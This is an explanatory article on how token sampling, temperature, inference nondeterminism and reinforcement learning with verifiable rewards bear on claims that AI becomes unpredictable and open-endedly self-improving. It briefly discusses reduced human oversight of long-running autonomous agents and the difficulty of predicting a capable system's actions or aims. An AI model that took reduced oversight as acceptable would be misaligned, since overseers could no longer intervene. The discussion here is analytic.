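# Can random sampling and reinforcement learning make a capable AI unpredictable and self-improving?

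## What does the claim say, and how do sampling and reinforcement learning work?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a simple routine picks one, usually using a random number. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

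Developers now use random sampling and reinforcement learning together. The combination invites a large claim, that a capable model which acts partly at random and trains on whatever worked will show unpredictability, self-improvement and open-endedness. *Unpredictability* means that nobody can foresee the system's behaviour. *Self-improvement* means that the system gets better through its own activity. *Open-endedness* means that the improvement never ends.

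Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. A program that rolls dice is unpredictable but never improves. A noughts-and-crosses program that trains by playing against itself does improve, but it stops at perfect play, where every game is a draw. A chess program might improve for as long as its engineers keep rewriting it, without contributing to the improvement itself. Unpredictability also comes in degrees, since a person may be unable to predict a model's next word but still know quite well what sort of answer it will give.

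### From scores to a token

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens and, after reading a prompt, gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by the total, 11.11. The tokens' probabilities are therefore 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. A setting called temperature can make the probabilities more or less even by dividing the scores before softmax is applied. To draw a token, the computer takes a random number between 0 and 1. It picks the first token if the number is below 0.665, the second if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and the third if it is higher. The new token joins the text, the network computes scores for the next position, and the process repeats until the computer draws a token that marks the end.

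In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, and a language model with its current weights is a policy in exactly this sense. *LamPO* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, writes the probability of a whole response as a product over its tokens:

π(o | q) = π(y₁ | q) × π(y₂ | q, y₁) × π(y₃ | q, y₁, y₂) × …

Here q is the prompt, o is the response and y₁, y₂, y₃ are its tokens, each with a probability that depends on everything before it. The product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at every step, the chance of choosing it 100 times in a row is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Two long attempts at the same problem will nearly always differ, though perhaps only in wording.

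### One reinforcement-learning update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, takes its scores from a verifier such as a unit test or a known answer. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) states the goal as choosing the weights θ that maximise the average reward:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

In this formula, x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response the model samples for it, and R is the reward. The algorithm can't average over every response the model might write, so it estimates the average from a few samples. According to *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), the dominant RLVR methods sample these responses in groups, and the representative method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

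Take one maths problem. The model samples, say, eight complete attempts at it, which researchers call rollouts. A checker compares each final answer with the known answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two attempts match. The algorithm then works out how far each reward lies from the group's average, using the formula that *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sets out:

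Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

The reward of attempt i is rᵢ, the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards are μ and σ, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With two successes in eight, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433, so each correct attempt gets an "advantage" of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then changes the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

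Suppose the three-token model draws its third token, which had a probability of 9%, that this earns an advantage of +1, and that training can change the scores directly. With softmax and a step size of 1, the update raises the drawn token's score by one minus its probability and lowers each other score by that token's own probability. The scores move from 2, 1 and 0 to about 1.33, 0.76 and 0.91, and the third token's probability rises from 9% to about 30%. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes weights that every prompt shares, so an update on one problem can shift the model's behaviour on others.

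GRPO limits how much one batch of samples can change the policy. *RISE* (2026), which applies GRPO to models that handle both images and text, describes the usual way to do this. The algorithm divides a response's new probability by its old one and clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1. If the band extends 20% on each side, a good response that had a probability of 1% earns no further credit in that round once its probability passes 1.2%.

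*Blockwise Advantage Estimation* notes that GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt. If an attempt reaches the right answer through a false step, training therefore reinforces the false step too. Only other attempts in which the same step leads to failure can make it less likely again.

### Why the attempts have to differ

If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *LamPO* states that the update for a response depends only on its deviation from the group mean. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, the verifier would score all eight attempts equally, and the model would never start learning from that prompt.

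How often a group contains both successes and failures depends on the chance p that a single attempt succeeds. For eight independent attempts, the probability of a mixed group is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% at p = 50%, but only about 8% at p = 1% or p = 99%, so more than nine groups in ten are wasted on problems the model almost never or almost always solves. At p = 0 the probability is zero, however long the training runs. Some methods reduce this waste. REINFORCE++, which *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* discusses alongside GRPO, normalises rewards over a whole batch of prompts, so a group of eight failures can still count as worse than average. But the model then learns only what to avoid on that prompt, because there is no success to reinforce.

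Like biological evolution, this loop combines variation, selection and retention. Sampling produces varied attempts, the verifier's scores determine which are reinforced, and the changed weights retain the result. One large difference is that mutations arise without regard to what helped in earlier generations, whereas each update to a model makes attempts like the successful ones more common in the next round.

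### Counting success over several attempts

Because a model gives different answers on different tries, a single-attempt score leaves out part of what it can do. Researchers therefore report *pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves. For one problem with success chance p, and independent attempts, the probability is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k averages this over all the problems in the test. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred tries. In practice evaluators do not know p. They draw n attempts, more than k, count the c successes, and compute the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success.

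The ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. Suppose model A always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while model B solves each problem 5% of the time. Model A leads 50% to 5% at k = 1, but at k = 100 it still scores 50% while model B scores over 99%. Which model is more capable depends on whether someone can pick out a correct answer among the hundred, but pass@k counts the problem as solved either way. Guessing also scores well on pass@k when there are few possible answers. On multiple-choice questions with four options, picking at random gives a pass@10 of about 94%.

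### From Turing's child machine to the "Era of Experience"

The idea of combining random trials with reward is as old as AI research. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. A reward signal would make the events before it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal would make them less likely. He had tried this on a small scale, but admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

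Turing also thought it "probably wise to include a random element in a learning machine". He illustrated this with a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A systematic search tries 51, 52 and so on, while a random search picks numbers from the range at random. The random search needs no record of earlier tries and can't get stuck in a long stretch without solutions. It does badly on this puzzle because the only answer is 81, which the systematic search reaches on its 31st try and the random search finds after about 150 tries on average. Turing's argument assumed that there are many solutions, and he believed this was true of learning because a great many forms of behaviour would satisfy the teacher.

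He also saw that if rewards and punishments are the only channel, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them. A pass-or-fail verifier similarly provides at most one bit per attempt, which helps explain why the training loop needs so many attempts.

Turing gave an example of unpredictability that involved no learning. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. A fixed rule can be as hard for an outsider to predict as a random draw. Turing also compared self-sustaining improvement to an atomic pile above critical size, where a disturbance keeps growing instead of dying away as it would in a smaller pile. He asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" in its ideas, and left the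 question open.

*Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* (1952), by the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, answered yes, according to the editor's introduction to a later collection of his papers, *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. The condition is that the machine can use information from its own experience, so that its environment contributes to its design. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby explained how this could work. He argued that new ideas are easy to produce, since any random source will generate them, and that the hard part is selecting among them. A child's doodles could include a correct trigonometric identity, and he calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell one out, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second.

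Selection, however, can work in two stages. Someone who decides which of two plumbers to telephone makes a one-bit choice, and the secretary who then finds the number among 50,000 in the directory makes a 15.6-bit choice. Similarly, a designer can choose a test, and a machine can use it to choose among far more possibilities than the designer ever looked at. Ashby had built a small example, the Homeostat. When its four needles left their central positions, the machine tried new internal settings from a stock of about 300,000 random ones until the needles settled again. Ashby did not know in advance which settings would work.

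Ashby's account supports self-improvement beyond what the designer could do by hand, and a good deal of unpredictability. It does not support open-endedness, because the Homeostat stops changing once its needles are steady. Ashby also acknowledged that blind search can take far too long. A problem with a thousand parts and a hundred options for each has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any machine to try. If a machine can test each part separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which take little more than a day at one per second. Prior knowledge also shortens the search. A language model gets this knowledge from training on human text, so most of its samples are at least sensible attempts.

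The strong modern version of the claim comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They argue that imitating people cannot carry AI far past human knowledge and that agents will soon outgrow any fixed method of producing training data. The data has to improve as the agent does, which happens when the agent learns from the results of its own actions. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

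They set conditions that the short maths-problem loop above does not meet. Agents should learn over long streams of experience, act directly in the world, and plan by considering the effects of their actions. Rewards should come from measured consequences, such as exam results or the strength of a material, because an agent that depends on a human rater's opinion cannot find strategies the rater fails to appreciate. In their view, a random draw is useful only for what the agent learns by trying something new.

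*Welcome to the Era of Experience* is a position paper, and its evidence is strongest where a simulator or proof checker gives quick, exact feedback. Silver and Sutton concede that long-running autonomous agents leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that the time physical experiments take may slow self-improvement. Crouse (2025) reported the proposal in April 2025 in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, now aims to go further and train agents with no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sequoia is an investor, and its article describes the company's goal but doesn't show that the approach works.

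### What "without a fixed end" means

"No fixed end" is too vague to test without a definition. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) offers one. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or successive versions of a game-playing policy, and an observer studies them and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are *novel*, meaning that there are always later artifacts that are harder to predict, and *learnable*, meaning that seeing more of the history always improves the observer's predictions.

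In symbols, ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the artifacts up to time t, and E is the average over any randomness in the artifacts. Novelty requires that

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability requires that

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The novelty condition fixes the observer's knowledge at time t and considers later artifacts, while the learnability condition fixes the artifact and increases how much the observer has to study.

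Randomness alone fails this test. Hughes and colleagues consider a television that shows pure noise. An observer soon learns the statistics of the noise. The observer still can't predict each frame in detail, but later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the sequence is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the sequence is novel again, but it isn't learnable because past frames no longer help the observer predict future ones. A language model with frozen weights that answers one prompt forever is like the first television, because its outputs vary but all come from one fixed distribution. For the sequence to stay open-ended, something else has to change, such as the weights or the tasks.

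The observer matters because novelty and learnability both depend on what the observer can predict. In one of the paper's examples, a system designs aircraft. A mouse can learn nothing from the designs, an engineering student finds them both new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aeronautics finds nothing new in them. The system is open-ended only for the student. Hughes and colleagues put human observers first, for usefulness and safety. But by the human standard, a system that kept making discoveries after people could no longer follow them would stop counting as open-ended.

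The definition also measures surprise, not quality, so open-endedness does not guarantee improvement. It also separates endless novelty from novelty that lasts for a while. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go program that trained by playing against itself, as open-ended within its one game, because players could learn from its moves and it kept finding policies that beat them. AdA, an agent that trained on a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept showing new skills for about a month and then began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. Any experiment covers a finite period, so it can show that a system has stalled, or that it has not stalled yet, but not that it will continue forever.

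## Does random sampling make a model unpredictable?

Random sampling makes a language model unpredictable only in a limited sense, like a television showing pure noise. Nobody can tell which token the model will sample next, but the network has already computed the probability of every possible token, and whoever runs the model can read those probabilities.

### Temperature and seeds

Temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. At temperature T, softmax gives token i the probability

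pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the token's score and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Take the three-token model again, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. A temperature of 0.5 turns the scores into 4, 2 and 0, which widens the gaps between them. A temperature of 2 turns them into 1, 0.5 and 0, which narrows the gaps.

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 | Effective number of tokens |
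|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 2.8 |

The last column is calculated from entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the options. Entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and e^H is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy.

Temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability. As the temperature T approaches zero, the probability of the top-ranked token approaches 1. Software treats a temperature of exactly zero as an instruction to take the top-ranked token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

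Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, including ones that make no sense in context. If each token had a 1% chance of being nonsense, a 300-token answer would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one nonsense token. Developers therefore often remove the least likely tokens before sampling. A common method, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the three-token model keeps its first two tokens, which have a combined probability of 0.91, and never draws the third.

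Random sampling can make a single draw uncertain while leaving the totals over many draws predictable. At temperature 1 without trimming, someone who bets on the first token will lose about one time in three. Over 1,000 draws, though, that token should come up about 665 times, and in 95% of such runs the count will fall between roughly 635 and 695.

Someone who knows the seed can predict even a single draw. Computers usually get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed rule that turns a starting number (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so an engineer who records the seed can reproduce an answer at any temperature, provided the system repeats the model's arithmetic exactly.

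LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, uses the seed to produce random-looking noise for each token, adds the noise to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution and can be computed as −ln(−ln u), where u is a number between 0 and 1. If the three tokens get u = 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95, their scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.81, 1.67 and 2.97, so SGLang picks the third. Over many seeds, each token is picked exactly as often as softmax prescribes, but any one seed gives the same token every time.

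People who use a model over the internet have less control. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, an older guide for developers, describes outputs as only "(mostly) deterministic" when users set a seed. Microsoft promises a best effort and warns that longer responses are generally less repeatable. Some of these controls may be disappearing. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores users' temperature and top-p settings. A user in a forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has marked its seed setting for removal. Outside users may therefore face uncertainty that the company running the model could remove.

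### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the first sum rounds to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

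Large models need billions of additions for each token. Thinking Machines Lab argues that parallel processing isn't the main reason the order of these additions changes, though engineers often blamed it. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most of these models, have many small processors. If each added its result to a total as soon as it finished, the order would depend on which finished first, but the lab says the calculations that produce a model's answer almost never add results that way. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

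The lab traces the variation to server load. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. A small batch would leave some processors idle, so the software splits each sum among more of them, which changes the order of addition and slightly changes the result. An identical batch would produce the same answer, but a user controls only one request in the batch and can't see the others. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on making outputs repeatable, describes how these small differences build up through the network's layers and from one token to the next, until the model picks a different token.

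To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The lab then replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

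Repeatability made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS later cut the average slowdown to about 34% in its own tests. It recommends the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducing experiments. The feature is still in beta in vLLM, the serving program that the lab had modified, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation.

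*DiFR* (2025) notes that the fix gives identical results only while the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same. The output of a "mixture-of-experts" model can also depend on other people's requests in another way. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, and because each sub-network can take only a limited number of tokens, the choice can depend on what else is in the batch. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents calculations that remove one more source of variation by giving identical results however many GPUs share the model.

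Changing "Queens" to "New York City" does no harm, but when a model reasons at length, small differences can change its final answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. With BF16, a widely used 16-bit number format, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups in its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems. With the more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. On a larger maths test, over 90% of the model's answers diverged at some point between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format.

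Yuan and colleagues found that answers tend to diverge where the top two tokens are almost tied. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one setup, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. After that token, the two runs continued from different texts. Reasoning models write long answers, so they have more chances to diverge. The two models in the study that don't reason at length had standard deviations below two points on the same problems.

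The 9-point figure shouldn't be taken as typical. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points, and none of the four models had more than about eight billion parameters. When Yuan and colleagues instead sampled 64 answers to each problem and averaged the results, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy across set-ups fell to 0.37 points in BF16, although its exact answers were hard to reproduce.

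### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Skill can also make behaviour hard to predict, even when no chance is involved. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that an author cannot work out in detail what a far cleverer character would do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes predicting actions from predicting their outcome. An amateur playing against Garry Kasparov doesn't know which move Kasparov will make next, but can be almost certain that Kasparov will win. An amateur who could predict Kasparov's every move could play as well as he does by choosing the same moves.

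Chess ratings put a number on the predictable part. Under the Elo system, a player with a rating d points higher than the opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula uses only past results and contains nothing about the moves.

A chess player that picks legal moves at random is hard to predict move by move, but its result is easy to predict because it will lose to almost anyone. A strong chess program can run without random numbers and always make the same move in the same position, yet a weaker player who meets that position for the first time won't foresee the move. Removing randomness from a capable system therefore doesn't make its actions predictable.

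One way to predict what a program will do is to run a second copy of it, but the copy has to do the same work as the original and needs the same inputs. Those inputs are easy to supply for a chess position. For an AI agent that reads live web pages and exchanges messages with people, they don't exist until the agent is at work. A recorded seed and a full log let an engineer replay what the agent did, which helps in finding faults, but they don't show what it will do next.

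The forecast that Kasparov will win also depends on knowing that he is trying to win and that he is good at chess. Someone who knew only a strong player's rating would wrongly forecast a win if that player was deliberately losing to a child. When a new AI system faces an unfamiliar task, people may be unsure of both its aims and its ability, and then they can't predict the outcome any better than its individual actions.

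### When acting at random helps

In some situations an agent does better by being unpredictable. The clearest case is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a footballer taking a penalty scores with these probabilities:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the left | 40% | 90% |
| Kick to the right | 90% | 60% |

A penalty kicker who always goes left will soon face a keeper who always dives left, and will score 40% of the time. Always going right gives 60% once the keeper adapts. Suppose instead that the kicker goes left with probability x. The chance of scoring is 0.9 − 0.5x if the keeper dives left and 0.6 + 0.3x if the keeper dives right. Both are about 71% when x = 0.375. The keeper can know this probability exactly and still gain nothing, as long as each kick's direction stays secret until the kick.

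Game theorists call such a rule a mixed strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has an optimal strategy for each side, which may be mixed. Randomness prevents an opponent from exploiting a pattern. It only needs to be hidden from that opponent, so numbers generated from a secret seed would be enough. Randomizing also makes the overall result more predictable, because the kicker scores 71% of the time whatever the keeper does. In chess, where both players see the whole board, there is an optimal strategy that uses no randomness.

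Randomness can partly make up for a lack of memory when an agent sees only part of its situation. Suppose there are three rooms in a row, with a prize in the middle one. The agent is equally likely to start in either end room, and the two look identical. An agent without memory that follows a fixed rule must make the same move every time it sees an end room. If the rule is "go right", it finds the prize at once from the left room but walks into the wall forever in the right room. If it flips a coin at each step instead, it reaches the prize in two steps on average from either room. An agent that remembers its last move does better, because it can go right and then, if that fails, go left, which takes 1.5 steps on average.

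When the agent can see everything relevant, random choice has no advantage. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the full state of the world, and the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action, perhaps with some chance involved. If there are finitely many states and actions and the agent maximises its total reward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because a random choice is worth the weighted average of its options. If one action leads to an expected total reward of 10 and another to 6, choosing the first 70% of the time gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, which is less than always choosing the first. The same argument holds in every state.

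The result guarantees that a best deterministic policy exists, but an agent that has not yet learned it may have to try actions at random to find out how well they work. A language model also differs from an agent in a fully observed process, because it has access to the conversation but not to the user's thoughts or the files it hasn't opened. Still, the conversation gives it a memory, so unlike the agent in the three rooms, it doesn't need to choose at random to avoid repeating a mistake. When a model gives a single answer and has no opponent, sampling has no advantage over the best fixed choice. Sampling is useful for producing several different attempts, for training or for a person to choose from.

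### How varied are sampled answers?

Several attempts are useful only if they differ in more than wording. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers do, using 100 requests that have no single right answer, drawn from about 26,000 that people had put to chatbots. They studied more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1, with top-p at 0.9. The researchers compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common.

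In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced identical sentences.

Jiang and colleagues overstate how random their settings are when they call them "maximally aggressive sampling". A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and top-p removes some of the unlikely tokens. They also ran the models at a temperature of 2 with min-p, which drops tokens whose probability is too small compared with that of the most likely token. Even then, 61% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8.

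Jiang and colleagues compare these numbers with the similarity of randomly paired answers from the whole collection, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question will be far more alike than that, because they share a topic. From the original answers, they picked out pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the answers into ideas.

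The effect is smaller in this comparison but doesn't disappear. In the min-p run, pairs of answers passed the 0.8 mark two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither group has a set of human answers to the same requests, so it is still unknown whether models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers, but dropped the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

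Their most direct evidence comes from labeling answers instead of using embeddings. They asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 604 of the 750 answers, or 80.5%. Someone who predicted a river before each draw would have been right about four times in five, even without being able to guess the sentence. Many answers listed several metaphors, but among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number of comparisons (calculated like the effective number of tokens above) was only 1.86.

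Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so the figure overstates how similar metaphors are in general. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it nearly as often. But the example shows why sampling tokens at random doesn't necessarily produce many ideas. If most of the likely continuations lead to a river, different draws will mostly give different sentences about rivers. Reinforcement learning can concentrate the probabilities further, an effect researchers call entropy collapse.

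Changing the prompt shifted the probabilities more usefully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and the labelling model could classify fewer of the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the new prompts brought in more ideas.

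## Can randomness give a model abilities it lacks?

A language model that keeps sampling will, in principle, eventually write almost any text, including a correct proof of an unsolved conjecture. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any finite text can appear unless the software discards unlikely tokens. That possibility amounts to an ability only if a success appears in a reasonable time and somebody can recognise it.

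### How many attempts a rare success takes

As with pass@k, n independent attempts with success chance p all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

This is about 3,000 attempts at a success rate of one in a thousand, and about three billion at one in a billion. At one second per attempt, the first search takes 50 minutes and the second takes 95 years.

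Small changes in the model's probabilities matter far more than making more attempts. Suppose a problem has only one solution, 20 tokens long. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, an attempt succeeds about once in a million tries, and a 95% chance of finding the solution takes roughly three million attempts. If training raises each probability to 80%, about 260 attempts are enough. A program that picks every token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 100,000 has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ per attempt, so no computer could ever finish that search.

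By the same formula, if 10,000 attempts all fail, p is probably below 3 in 10,000, but it may not be zero.

### Recognising a success

The rarer a model's right answers are, the more reliably a checker has to reject wrong ones. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only 9% of the accepted answers are right. Drawing more samples doesn't change this share. To raise it to 90%, the checker would have to accept no more than about one wrong answer in 9,000.

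Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (*Large Language Monkeys*, 2024) measured how often models find a right answer and how often a selection method then picks it. They drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem in maths and programming, and 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt. With 250 attempts, at least one passed the tests for 56% of the faults, compared with 43% fixed by the best single-attempt system at the time. About 11% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could pass or fail the same code on different runs, but removing those problems left the results similar.

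Without an automatic check, extra attempts did little to help pick out right answers in maths. On problems from the MATH dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found at least one right answer for 82.9% in 100 attempts and for 98.44% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick out the right answers without an answer key. They took the most common answer, the answer that a reward model (a network trained to rate answers) scored highest, or the winner of a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting will almost never pick a right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, because some wrong answer will nearly always be more common.

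Only the final number counted, so some of the "right" answers may have been guesses. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier problems and found over 90% of it valid, but those answers came from the same fairly capable Llama model. The much smaller Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000, and lucky guesses could explain part of that gain. Guessing a working program is much harder. None of the eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved any contest programming problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. Gemma-2B, with only about two billion parameters, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the same problems.

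These models are old now, but newer ones also solve some problems only occasionally, and this is common enough that developers plan their tests around it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, uses pass@k with many samples on hard problems because results vary widely between attempts. It describes two other recent base models, from the Qwen and Nemotron families, that can solve difficult tasks without worked examples, even if few of their samples succeed.

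### Better sampling from the same model

If a model's right answers are rare, a different way of sampling might make them more common without any training. Karan and Du tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) by raising the probability of each whole response to a power α and sampling in proportion to the result. With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely as the other.

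Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it works on one token at a time and ignores how the response could continue. Suppose token A has a probability of 40% and only one possible continuation, while token B has 60%, split evenly among three continuations. The response starting with A is then the most likely, at 40% against 20% for each of the others. With α = 2, the probability of each complete response is squared, which gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a total of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A is chosen 57% of the time. At the equivalent temperature, 0.5, the token probabilities are squared instead, giving 0.4² for A and 0.6² for B, so B is chosen 69% of the time. Karan and Du argue that this difference matters for reasoning, where a token that looks attractive at first can lead to a poor argument.

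Nobody can compute the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the result with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from statistical physics. The model writes a block of text. The algorithm picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability

min{1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)]}

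Here p is the model's probability for the text, and q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. When the two q terms are equal, the algorithm always accepts a more likely version, and at α = 4 it accepts one that is half as likely one time in 16. After ten trials, the model adds another block of 192 tokens and the process repeats.

Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO training on maths problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one final answer. MATH500 contains maths problems and HumanEval contains programming problems.

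| Test and model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
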